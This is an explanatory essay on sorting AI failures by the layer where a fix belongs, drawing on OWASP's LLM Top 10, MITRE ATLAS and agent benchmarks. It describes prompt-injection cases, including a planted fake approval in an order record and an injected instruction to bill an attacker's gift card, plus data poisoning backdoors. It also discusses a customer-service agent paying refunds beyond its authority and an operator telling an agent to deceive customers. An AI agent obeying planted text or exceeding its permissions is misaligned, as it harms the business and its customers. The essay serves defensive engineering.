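# Classifying AI safety failures by where the fix has to be made

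## Symptom, cause and remedy: what it means to sort failures by the fix

A failure taxonomy is a scheme that sorts failures or risks into named classes. Many AI safety taxonomies exist. Some are ranked lists of weaknesses, such as the security foundation OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models. Others list attackers' techniques or sort risks by the harm they do. A different approach is to sort each failure by where someone would have to make a change to prevent it from happening again. The case for this is mostly practical, because different people control different parts of an AI product. The company that trains a model often doesn't write its instructions, and a third party may run the payment system that the model can reach. If a failure is attributed to the wrong part, the people asked to fix it won't be able to.

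### An overpaid refund and four places to fix it

In a constructed example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model connected to tools for reading orders and issuing refunds. Under shop policy, the agent may refund up to $100, and larger refunds go to the finance team. A customer complains about a broken $180 lamp and demands $250 for the lamp and the trouble, and the agent pays it.

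Test suites for agents contain similar cases. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and Finance has not approved it. The agent fails if it promises the money anyway or claims to have passed the request on. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a dialogue in which a retail agent offers to refund a $989.70 tablet to a customer's Mastercard. The customer had paid by gift card, and the shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card on file.

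The symptom is what an observer sees go wrong, in this case $250 leaving the shop's account. The remedy layer is the part of the system, or of the world around it, where a change would stop the failure from recurring. The shop can choose among four such layers.

| Remedy layer | What it covers | A fix for the refund | Likely owner of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that make up the model; only further training or a replacement model changes them | Train the model to hold to a stated limit when a customer presses it | The model's developer |
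| Scaffold (or harness) | The software and text around the model: instructions, tools, memory, control loop | Rewrite the instructions so that they state the limit and what to do above it | The team that builds the agent |
| Deployment architecture | The permissions, isolation, data flows and checks within which the model and its scaffold run | Make the payment system reject any refund over $100 that comes from the agent | The shop's payments engineers |
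| Institutions | The organisations, procedures, standards, markets and laws that decide how people build, test and use AI | Change who approves refunds | The shop's management |

The owner of the remedy is the person or body with both the power and the duty to change the layer. A party can have one without the other. A shop that rents its model over the internet must answer to its accountants for the lost money, but it cannot retrain the model. The layers also depend on one another. A new approval rule does little until an engineer removes the agent's power to pay large refunds, so an institutional remedy often takes the form of a change to the deployment.

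### From symptom to cause, and from cause to fix

Engineers who study dependable computing settled much of the vocabulary before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error behind it. Because the cause has to be judged, two competent investigators may disagree about it. The definition of failure also covers systems that meet their specification when the specification is wrong. If nobody at the shop wrote down the $100 limit, a payment above it is still a failure, even though every component worked as specified.

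The same $250 could be paid out for different reasons. Perhaps the instructions stated the limit and the model gave way when the customer became upset. Perhaps they left the limit out or gave last year's. Or perhaps the customer planted a note in the order record claiming that a manager had approved the payment, and the model acted on it. That would be prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The operator's own instructions can also be at fault. In another task from the enterprise benchmark, the operator tells the agent never to admit that the company has denied a refund and to reply that the request is with Finance, so an agent that obeys deceives the customer.

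Labels that describe the event do not separate these cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) includes a rubric for grading customer-service agents, and the lamp refund could fall under two of its headings. Financial accuracy covers refunds that exceed what the customer paid, and policy circumvention covers agents that make unauthorised exceptions under emotional pressure. The second is closer to a cause, but the shop could not tell from either heading whether to edit a prompt or call its payments engineer.

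Some symptoms predict their root cause much better than others. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and coded each one separately for fault type, symptom and root cause. Changes in the outside software that a project depends on accounted for 26 of the 28 failed installations. When the symptom was an agent behaving oddly, the most common root cause was trouble keeping track of the agent's state, which accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. The lamp refund looks more like odd behaviour than like a failed installation, so the shop should expect its first guess to be wrong fairly often. It may be wrong even more often than these figures suggest, because the sample came from code repositories, whose maintainers generally cannot retrain a model, and none of the twelve root causes in the study is a defect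 in the weights.

Even when the cause of a failure is known, the fix can be made in more than one place. For the planted note, a developer could train the model to disregard instructions that turn up in data, or the agent's builders could label text from customers as untrusted before the model reads it. The system could also block the payment even if the model tries to make it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this last option with a retail agent that follows an injected instruction and tries to bill a price difference to an attacker's gift card. A check between the model and its tools blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account, but the model remains as susceptible to planted text as before.

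A scheme can divide failures into layers without sorting them by remedy. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides AI failures into four levels according to where they arise: technical components, operational loops, agent conduct, and network and governance arrangements. Under this scheme, the lamp refund is a failure of conduct because the agent exceeded its authority. But for operating procedures, the paper calls for permissions and independent policy gates "that the agent cannot waive". These controls belong to the deployment architecture, a different layer from the one where the failure arose.

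### Can fix, fixes best, must fix

A failure's "remedy layer" could mean any layer that can fix it, the layer that can fix it most efficiently, or the only layer where a fix would be enough. People who disagree about where a failure belongs may be using different definitions, and each definition calls for quite different evidence.

One successful repair is enough to show that a layer can fix a failure, as long as the other layers are left unchanged when the cases are rerun. Sankar and colleagues added a check that refuses any call a formal policy forbids, and tested it with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. That zero is partly true by construction, because the count uses the same policy that the check enforces. A language model acting as judge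 provided a less circular measure. It flagged rule-breaking in 9.7% of episodes without the check, and in 6.5% when the check was on and gave the agent a reason for each refusal. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a change to the deployment can stop violations of rules that have been written formally, provided that every consequential call passes through the check and the records it consults are accurate.

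As a sorting rule, though, "can" is too easy to satisfy. All four fixes for the lamp refund might satisfy it, which would put the failure in four classes instead of one.

Asking for the best layer shortens the list but requires more evidence, because someone has to try fixes at several layers on the same cases and measure the drawbacks of each. The τ²-bench experiment only compares a check with no check, leaving out retraining and better instructions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes prompts alone as an unreliable way to enforce business rules of this kind, which is a claim about the best layer and favours deployment over scaffold. The claim seems plausible for a refund cap, which an engineer can write as a comparison between two numbers, but it is less obviously right for an instruction such as "be generous with loyal customers".

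A remedy's side effects can also change which remedy is best. In a second test, on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks called DTap, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Under the security engineering rule of least privilege, a component gets only the permissions its task needs. The read-only setting was stricter, because it withheld permissions that many of the harmless tasks needed. Success on the harmless telecom tasks, which require no changes to records, stayed the same. Read-only access may therefore be the best remedy for a shop whose agent only answers questions, but a poor one if the agent has to issue refunds.

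Which fix is best also depends on who is paying, and the answer can change over time. Retraining may be the cheapest fix for a developer with thousands of customers who all suffer the same failure, but a single shop cannot buy it. An external check could stop being the best fix if a later model follows a written limit reliably enough.

The claim that a fix must go in a particular layer is the hardest to support. It needs either an argument that no change elsewhere could work or a record of failure at every other layer. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) is a serious attempt to support such a claim. It studies systems that divide a document among several worker agents and merge their findings into one report. These systems are bad at noticing contradictions between distant sections. Fukui kept the documents, the planted contradictions, the method of division and the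 scoring fixed, and varied only the model, testing five generations from one developer and five models from other providers. Neither larger models nor extended reasoning solved the problem. The paper also argues that a worker holding one part of a document cannot see a conflict with a part it does not hold, however capable it is.

Together these make a good case that better weights will not fix this failure, but do not show which of the remaining layers must be changed. Fukui recommends avoiding arrangements in which no agent sees the whole document. That is most naturally a change to the scaffold, but a company could get the same result by forbidding divided review of important documents. Ruling out one layer is still useful, and probably more common than proving that only one layer will work.

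Where to fix the lamp refund depends on what the shop wants. Training or clearer instructions may be enough to make overpayments rare. But if the shop wants to rule out automatic refunds above $100, the limit has to be in something the model cannot override, because a language model's output varies and no amount of training has so far guaranteed what it will be.

### What taxonomies are for

Organisations classify failures partly because fully investigating each one is expensive. *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited*, a paper on ordinary software, describes classification as an attempt to keep the benefits of root-cause analysis while cutting its cost. The right classes depend on which of those benefits an organisation wants.

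A classification used for counting should put each failure in exactly one class, and two people working separately should choose the same one. A classification used for communication needs names that everyone recognises and can use early. A support clerk can report an overpaid refund within a minute of seeing it, but nobody can responsibly report a deployment failure until an engineer has looked into it. Setting priorities requires information about frequency and severity, and the remedy layer doesn't show either. The repair for a missing refund cap is the same whether the gap could let through $250 or $250,000.

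Sorting failures by remedy is most clearly useful for assigning work. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) classifies an agent's failed runs by "the layer that owns its remedy" and names an owner for each layer, so the label also identifies who is responsible for the fix. A ranked list of dangers has a different purpose, and it would be unreasonable to fault either scheme for serving the other's purpose poorly.

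### Two precedents from ordinary software

Researchers at IBM tried something similar in the early 1990s. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) wanted to give developers feedback while a project was still running. One existing method was to ask the programmer who had fixed a defect which stage of the work had introduced it. They thought this was a good opinion survey but a poor measurement, so they recorded what the programmer had just changed instead. A defect was of the type "assignment" if the repair was a few lines that set a value, and "function" if it called for a formal design change. The other six types were interface, checking, timing/serialization, build/package/merge, documentation and algorithm. The choice of type, they wrote, "is implied by the eventual correction", and recording it took a programmer four minutes at most.

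To get from defect types to a diagnosis, Chillarege and colleagues linked each type to the stage of development it usually reflects (function defects to high-level design, for instance) and tracked how the proportions changed over time. In one software component, function defects had grown to almost half of the total by the last period of testing, which suggested re-examining the design instead of testing harder. The team chose that component because they already knew its development had gone badly, so the example is good evidence that the data contained the signal but weaker evidence that a team would have noticed it without hindsight.

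The IBM scheme based only a defect's type on its correction. Severity had its own scale, from 1 to 4. Another field, the trigger, recorded the circumstances that exposed the defect, such as heavy load or recovery from a crash. Support staff could often fill in the trigger early, but the type had to wait for the repair. That delay is a problem for applying the idea to AI, because the method's accuracy came from describing work that somebody had just finished, and many AI failures have no accepted fix. Labeling one of those failures by its remedy means predicting the fix, which has the same weakness that Chillarege and colleagues saw in asking programmers for their opinions. The scheme is still used for code, where a fix usually exists. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) uses its types to compare defects in human-written and AI-generated programs.

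The other precedent is a rule for counting software security flaws. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known flaw an identifier, so that vendors, researchers and users can be sure they are discussing the same one. Analysts have to decide whether a report describes one flaw or several, and they used to do this partly by type of vulnerability. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper for the US Department of Homeland Security, explained why this worked poorly. Security specialists had never agreed whether a type should reflect the cause of a flaw, its impact or the method of attack. The paper proposed asking instead whether someone could fix the flaw independently of the others. HSSEDI expected the change to cut processing time by about 10%, but also expected some entries to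 lose technical detail.

The programme adopted the test. A later version, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules*, made clear that the vendor only had to be able to fix the bugs separately, not actually do so. This is the "can" reading, and it causes less trouble here than it would in sorting, because the analyst only has to decide how many flaws there are. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), keep the test. They also keep a default from the 2016 proposal, that an analyst who is unsure whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one identifier. Another rule comes close to the "must" reading. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's specification, the analyst asks whether the specification can be used securely. If it can, each faulty implementation gets its own identifier. If it can't, they all share one,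 because no implementer could have avoided the flaw.

The CVE Program does not, however, use fixability to describe a flaw. Each record must separately state the vulnerability's type or cause, and analysts should assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available. The rules also acknowledge that interpreting "independently fixable" takes judgement, as the lamp refund suggests. Suppose the payment system had no cap and the agent's instructions did not mention the limit. An engineer could fix either omission without touching the other, which points to two flaws. But the money went out only because both protections were missing, and under the same rules, analysts should treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability.

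## The OWASP Top 10: a ranked list that mixes symptoms, causes and missing controls

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its Top 10 list of security risks in web applications. In 2023 it published a companion list for applications that use large language models (LLMs). Volunteers in its GenAI Security Project maintain that list and released the third edition at the start of August 2026. OWASP (2026) describes it as a guide for developers, architects, security teams and chief security officers, with attack scenarios and mitigations for each risk. Each entry pairs one name with several mitigations, so a reader can check whether the name points to the layer where the fix belongs.

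### How OWASP made the 2026 edition

For the first two editions, practitioners voted on which risks mattered most, and the votes decided the ranking. For 2026 the project also collected records of real incidents. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by type of risk.

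The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders reasoned that the list is a consensus product, and that one noisy year of data should not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of people who work on these systems.

Press accounts disagree about the resulting order; Cyber Security News, for example, put Unbounded Consumption tenth. The table below follows SC Media, whose article OWASP helped to produce, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* by HackerDNA, a security training company that checked the ranking against OWASP's release and source repository. Unbounded Consumption rose four places, although some vendors call Excessive Agency's rise from sixth to third the biggest on the list.

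### The ten entries

The mitigations in the table come from HackerDNA, SC Media, the vendor Superblocks, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by the vendor Invicti, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP does not classify its entries by remedy layer, so the second and fourth columns are an interpretation.

| 2026 entry (2025 rank) | What the name describes | Main mitigations | Remedy layers |
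|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection (1) | An attack | Separate trusted from untrusted input; limit tools; require human approval for consequential actions | Scaffold, deployment |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure (2) | A symptom | Filter outputs; hold less data; restrict what the model can retrieve | Deployment |
| 3. Excessive Agency (6) | A missing control | Offer fewer tools with fewer functions; narrow their permissions; require human sign-off | Scaffold, deployment |
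| 4. Supply Chain (3) | Where the cause came from | Check the origin of models; use safer file formats | Institutions, deployment |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning (4) | An attack | Revalidate data; retrain or replace the model | Weights, deployment |
| 6. Unbounded Consumption (10) | A missing control | Set quotas and spending caps; add circuit breakers that stop runaway agents | Deployment |
| 7. Misinformation (9) | A symptom | Ground answers in current, authoritative sources; verify claims before acting on them | Scaffold, deployment |
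| 8. Hidden Context Exposure (7, as System Prompt Leakage) | A symptom | Keep secrets out of the context; enforce permissions elsewhere | Scaffold, deployment |
| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (8) | The component at fault | Apply access control before the search runs; separate customers' data | Deployment |
| 10. Improper Output Handling (5) | A missing control | Validate and encode the model's output before other software uses it | Deployment |

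The names follow no single principle, so several can be correct for one failure. If a planted note in the order record led to the $250 lamp refund, the failure is Prompt Injection. It is also Excessive Agency, because the agent was able to make the payment. If the agent wrongly concluded that shop policy allowed the refund, the failure could also count as Misinformation, which in the 2026 edition includes wrong output that triggers an action.

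Every row of the table includes deployment, and only one includes weights. Re-sorting the list by remedy layer would put almost everything in the same class, which is a problem for sorting by remedy as well as for OWASP. The list leans toward deployment partly because it is written for people who build applications. Most of them rent their models and cannot retrain them, so the guide concentrates on what they can change. Shah and colleagues' study of open-source agent projects leaned toward deployment too.

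These readers would find a finer division more useful than the four layers. HackerDNA considers seven of the ten risks familiar web security problems in a new form. For instance, Excessive Agency is a kind of privilege escalation, and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses is largely an authorisation bug in systems that several customers share. Both fixes belong to the deployment architecture, but in a large company the first is usually the job of the team that manages accounts and permissions, and the second the job of the team that runs the databases.

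Some entries also group failures that need different fixes. Under Sensitive Information Disclosure, OWASP cites a November 2023 attack that used prompts with repeated tokens to make gpt-3.5-turbo reproduce more than 10,000 training examples memorised in its weights, for about $200. According to HackerDNA, most real leaks are more mundane: someone connects a search tool to an over-shared drive, and the tool returns a document that should never have been indexed. An administrator can fix that by changing the drive's permissions, without changing the model.

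Data and Model Poisoning is the entry whose name most reliably indicates that the fix is a change to the model's weights. An attacker who corrupts training data can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears, and no software patch removes it. But the entry also covers poisoned documents in a store that the model searches, and deleting those documents may be enough.

### Where the vote and the incidents disagreed

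Practitioners voted Prompt Injection the top risk, but it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count, which Invicti describes as the widest gap of any risk.

OWASP probably combined something other than plain ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, or made some allowance for the reason it gives for Prompt Injection's low count in the record. If it had averaged the ranks, with a quarter of the weight on the record, an entry that came tenth in the vote and first in the record would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, which is close to Misinformation's final position of seventh. Prompt Injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed about Sensitive Information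 Disclosure, which finished second overall. If both ranked it second, it would score 2 and finish ahead of Prompt Injection, which actually came first.

That reason is a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," OWASP wrote, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had overestimated the risk, so it can't show which explanation is right.

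Other evidence could show whether defences are preventing incidents or practitioners are overestimating the risk. If defences are preventing incidents, organisations with weak defences should suffer many more successful injections than comparable organisations with strong ones. Security logs should show many blocked attempts, and testers who switch the defences off should get through much more often. If practitioners are overestimating the risk, real attackers should rarely try, and poorly defended organisations should come to little more harm than the rest. Testing these predictions requires data on attempts and exposure, which a total of public incidents does not contain. The DTap tests by Sankar and colleagues confirm that injection is feasible, but a benchmark cannot show how often anyone attempts it against a real shop.

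HackerDNA reports that OWASP opens its guidance on prompt injection by admitting that there is no reliable way to prevent it, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. It would therefore be surprising if defences that stop injections outright were good enough to push the risk out of the top ten. Containment is a more plausible explanation for the low count, because a model might follow a planted instruction but have no access to anything valuable, in which case nobody would report an incident. If containment is the reason, that is good evidence for fixing these failures in the deployment architecture, but the incident record doesn't show whether an attack failed or succeeded harmlessly.

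OWASP also seems to treat successful defence differently from entry to entry. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, and HackerDNA says this is because it is well understood and can be fixed directly. On that account, good defence is a reason to keep one risk at the top and to move another to the bottom. The two decisions are consistent if the ranking reflects the effort needed to control a risk, which is different from the damage the risk does. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, instead attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent.

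The way incidents are labelled could also produce a low count for Prompt Injection. If a planted email makes an assistant leak a file, a classifier could reasonably label the incident by the method of attack, as injection, or by the result, as disclosure. A scheme with one label per incident would leave out of the injection count every case labelled by its result. In *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset of similar size, the maintainer emmanuelgjr avoids this problem by allowing several OWASP labels per incident and recording the method of attack separately.

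That dataset also shows how much a count depends on what is included. Its announced total of 7,725 incidents includes real attacks, software vulnerabilities, demonstrations by researchers and an entry for each probe in one vulnerability scanner. Because each entry is labelled as real-world, research, red-team or another category, a researcher could compare injection's share of laboratory attacks with its share of real ones. A large share in the laboratory and a small one outside would be consistent with the defence effect, but also with attackers preferring easier methods.

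Misinformation's high count also needs careful interpretation. The security vendor Mend.io, in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, infers that practitioners think mostly about attackers and so overlook failures that involve none. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, and an engineer spends three hours investigating it. The voters may well have missed a real danger, but some of the gap may also come from OWASP's choice of sources, since one would expect to find false answers in a database of AI harms. Patel similarly distinguishes the vote, which measures what practitioners worry about, from the record of what has caused harm.

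### Harang's critique of the 2025 edition

Rich Harang, who works in LLM security and contributed to the list's first edition, reviewed the 2025 edition entry by entry in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (January 2025). He thought the list was worth having and praised the entries on prompt injection and output handling. His main complaint was that the entries' names often did not match the threats under them, and that the recommended fixes often did not match the names. The 2026 edition changed some of this.

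Harang wanted to rename Excessive Agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", but OWASP kept the name. Its definition has three parts: excessive functionality, such as a document reader that can also delete files; excessive permissions, such as a read-only feature that connects through an account able to change records; and excessive autonomy, where no human approves an irreversible action. Harang's name fits the first two parts well but fits autonomy less well, because an agent may need the power to issue refunds and still need a person to confirm the large ones. Still, his name makes clear that an engineer left something out, whereas "Excessive Agency" could be mistaken for a trait of the model, which would lead readers to look for the fix in the wrong layer.

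Harang's objection to System Prompt Leakage may have had more effect, as OWASP later moved in the same direction. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Harang argued that developers should treat these instructions as public, and that the real danger is believing they are secret. He was glad that OWASP acknowledged this, but he wanted its advice to implement security controls outside the model to be the entry's first mitigation, not its fourth. In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and widened it to include tool descriptions and retrieved policy text. According to SC Media, developers should now assume that outsiders can discover this material, and should not rely on it alone to enforce permissions. OWASP also moved the general advice about controls outside the model to the front of the whole document. However, the new name still describes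 the exposure, so a developer who knew only the name might try to hide the context better.

Harang found that most of the mitigations listed for Unbounded Consumption after rate limiting dealt with attacks that unlimited queries make possible, such as copying a model, rather than with the unlimited queries themselves. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* was broad enough to include automated deployment with governance and approval workflows as its fifteenth mitigation. The 2026 version concentrates on attackers who can trigger expensive computation at almost no cost to themselves, and Invicti lists token-based cost controls, spending caps and circuit breakers among the remedies. These match the name much better, although Infosecurity Magazine still includes the theft of a model by cloning among the entry's harms.

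The mismatch was worse for Sensitive Information Disclosure, for which OWASP had suggested homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Harang pointed out that this protects users from an untrustworthy company that runs the model. It doesn't stop someone who can send prompts and read the replies from extracting data. He also complained that the entry mixed up training data, session data and metadata. OWASP now arranges the mitigations in tiers so that teams can adopt them gradually, but the entry has become broader. It covers leaks through tool calls, reasoning traces, logs and even response timing, so the label is less useful than before for identifying which fix is needed.

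Harang also thought that Data and Model Poisoning overlapped too much with Supply Chain, and that it left out the most important mitigation, controlling who can change the training data. The two entries still overlap, since a company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded adapter (a small add-on that modifies a model) could use either label. HackerDNA's summary of the new poisoning entry does not mention access control. It lists only remedies for after the damage, which are to revalidate data, retrain the model or replace it.

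Harang would have divided Vector and Embedding Weaknesses among Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain. OWASP kept it separate, and HackerDNA's account suggests a reason. Applications often store documents as vectors, lists of numbers that let software search by similarity of meaning. If an application searches every customer's documents before applying access control, the number of results and the response time can reveal what another customer has stored, even without any malicious text. Under Harang's arrangement, this could count as an authorisation error, but developers might then overlook the search index as the place to fix it.

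Finally, Harang doubted that Misinformation belonged on a list of security risks. OWASP has instead ranked it higher and extended it to false output that triggers actions in other systems. Harang's view is reasonable if a security risk must involve an attacker. But an engineer who wants to stop an agent from acting on a false belief may need the same permission checks whether or not an attacker planted the belief.

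### Component or actor

OWASP now publishes two lists, and the 2026 edition is the first to draw a boundary between them. The LLM list covers cases where the model is a component inside an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers cases where the model is an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. OWASP says neither list is complete without the other.

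The distinction between a component and an actor depends on what the model can do rather than what went wrong. A chatbot that misquotes a shop's refund policy is a component. The same model becomes an actor when the shop connects it to the payment system, and would become a component again if the shop removed the connection. Because the distinction depends on a deployment decision, it is more relevant to the fix than most of the ten names are.

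The component and agentic lists overlap, though. Excessive Agency is third on the component list, even though a model with no tools can hardly have this problem. OWASP handles this by cross-referencing the agentic list from both Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption. The lamp refund would therefore qualify for both lists, and a company that counted its failures under each would count it twice.

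Mend.io suggests ignoring the lists when making an inventory and asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can write to. The answers show how much damage a failure could do and where a limit would have to sit. This advice is sensible and easier to follow than deciding whether a model is an actor. It also works before anything has gone wrong, when there is no symptom to classify.

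### Building for a model that will be fooled

The project leaders open the 2026 edition by telling developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP expects models to be fooled, so the leaders recommend building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection had once seemed comparable to SQL injection, an attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent. He now regards prompt injection as unavoidable because a model receives its instructions and its data in the same stream of text.

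Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth, who also spoke to ReversingLabs, supports the recommendation because it moves the problem to a layer that security teams control. Nobody can guarantee what a model will do with untrusted text, but engineers can set firm limits on the accounts and records it can reach. This is a strong argument for preventing harmful actions at that layer. Training is still useful, because a model that is fooled less often will cause less trouble within those limits.

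Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, accepts the recommendation in principle but fears that the industry will respond by adding ever more gates and approval steps. He argues that an agent produces new behaviour on every run, so nobody can approve it all in advance. He would invest in detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt, which would require giving agents more agency. His argument has some merit for an agent that repairs software, because nobody can list every acceptable edit. It is much weaker for the lamp refund, because the payment system can compare $250 with $100 without predicting the agent's behaviour.

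Some of the ten category names reflect OWASP's recommendation better than others. Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Improper Output Handling all refer to something missing from the surrounding system. Prompt Injection, which is first on the list, describes only how the model is fooled, and a team that worked from the name alone could spend its whole budget on input filters. A better guide is the "lethal trifecta", a check that OWASP borrowed from the developer Simon Willison. An agent is in danger if it can do all three of the following: read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the most damaging line of attack. The check applies to several of the ten entries, and a team can use it directly to decide which ability to remove.

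Misinformation is the hardest entry to reconcile with the advice. If a false belief leads an agent to issue a refund, a limit on refunds will contain the loss. But if a customer reads a false refund policy in a chat window and throws away the receipt, an engineer could not have prevented the harm by restricting the model's permissions. So OWASP's mitigations for this entry include improving the answers by grounding them in reliable sources.

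The list also doesn't specify who should do the work. Mend.io argues that it should be neither the model nor the vendor that supplied it, since a checker built on the same model would share its blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, so it has an interest in that answer, but the question is a good one. OWASP's appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including a catalogue of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, which may help a specialist get from a label to a fix but could be too much for a small company. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2025), the machine-learning specialist Katharine Jarmul reviewed risk frameworks from OWASP and others and concluded that they overwhelm organisations. A shop could look up the lamp refund under Excessive Agency and learn that the agent needs narrower permissions, but it would still have to work out that its payments engineers must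 set them.

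## MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of attacks with a separate list of defences

MITRE's *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2026) lists attacks and defences separately, whereas OWASP puts a danger and its remedies in one entry. MITRE is the American non-profit behind the CVE counting rules. ATLAS labels each defence by type and by the stages of a system's life at which it applies. If those labels matched the remedy layers, a company could classify a failure by the attack that caused it and read off the layer from the matching defence, so nobody would need a new taxonomy.

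### Tactics, techniques and case studies

MITRE built ATLAS with Microsoft and other contributors. It began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix and got its present name a year later, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. Its design comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving it. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp had planted a false approval in the order record. Planting it would be the indirect form of the technique LLM Prompt Injection, and getting the agent to issue the refund would be AI Agent Tool Invocation. The customer's final aim would fall under the tactic Impact, which includes manipulating business processes.

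Case studies describe particular attacks in these terms. MITRE labels 18 of the first 58 as incidents and the other 40 as exercises, in which researchers attacked a system as a test or demonstration. MITRE calls the defences mitigations and links them to the techniques they counter.

The catalogue is growing quickly. Version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). Version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). MITRE has since moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), which it now numbers by date. The May 2026 release had 101 techniques, according to an archived copy of AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026). The July release, 2026.07, still has 16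 tactics, along with 37 mitigations and at least 59 case studies.

### What MITRE records about each defence

MITRE assigns each of the 37 mitigations in the July release to at least one of three categories: Policy, Technical - AI, and Technical - Cyber (conventional computer security). Technical - AI has 17 mitigations, Technical - Cyber has 12 and Policy has 7. One more, AI Red Team, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, belongs to all three. A second field lists the life-cycle phases at which an organisation would apply each mitigation, and 26 of the 37 include deployment.

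So ATLAS has a second field with some information about the fix. The examples below compare this field with the four remedy layers. The last column is an interpretation, not part of MITRE's data.

| Mitigation | MITRE's category | Life-cycle phases | Remedy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Model Alignment (further training) | Technical - AI | Model engineering, model evaluation, deployment | Weights |
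| Generative AI Guidelines (instructions to the model) | Technical - AI | Model engineering, model evaluation, deployment | Scaffold |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | Technical - AI | Deployment | Deployment |
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Technical - Cyber | Deployment | Deployment |
| Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production | Policy | Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Deployment |
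| User Training | Policy | All six | Institutions |

ATLAS gives retraining a model and rewriting its instructions the same category and the same three phases, so these fields don't distinguish a change to the weights from a change to the scaffold. The shop with the refund agent cannot retrain the model, but it could rewrite the instructions in an afternoon. The Policy category does not match the institutional layer either. It includes making users prove their identity before they reach a production model, which is a job for an engineer.

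The categories seem to describe the kind of expertise a defence requires. That could help a large company decide which department to call, but not whether the company or its model supplier should do the work. MITRE ATLAS has no field for who is responsible for a defence. Its red-team entry leaves that choice to organisations, telling them to assign each finding to an owner and retest the system after the repair.

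Someone could add a field for the remedy layer by reading all 37 descriptions, though a few entries would need splitting. Generative AI Guardrails, for instance, covers both enforcing the model's instructions and checking permissions on its tools. Most techniques would also map to more than one layer, because MITRE recommends combining defences, such as alignment training with guardrails and guidelines.

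Keeping attacks and defences apart is still a good idea, and IBM's defect scheme also had separate fields for trigger and type. But IBM's types described actual repairs, whereas MITRE attaches its mitigations to techniques in general. MITRE's case studies have no field for the repair, though the text mentions any repair MITRE knows of.

### From technique to repair

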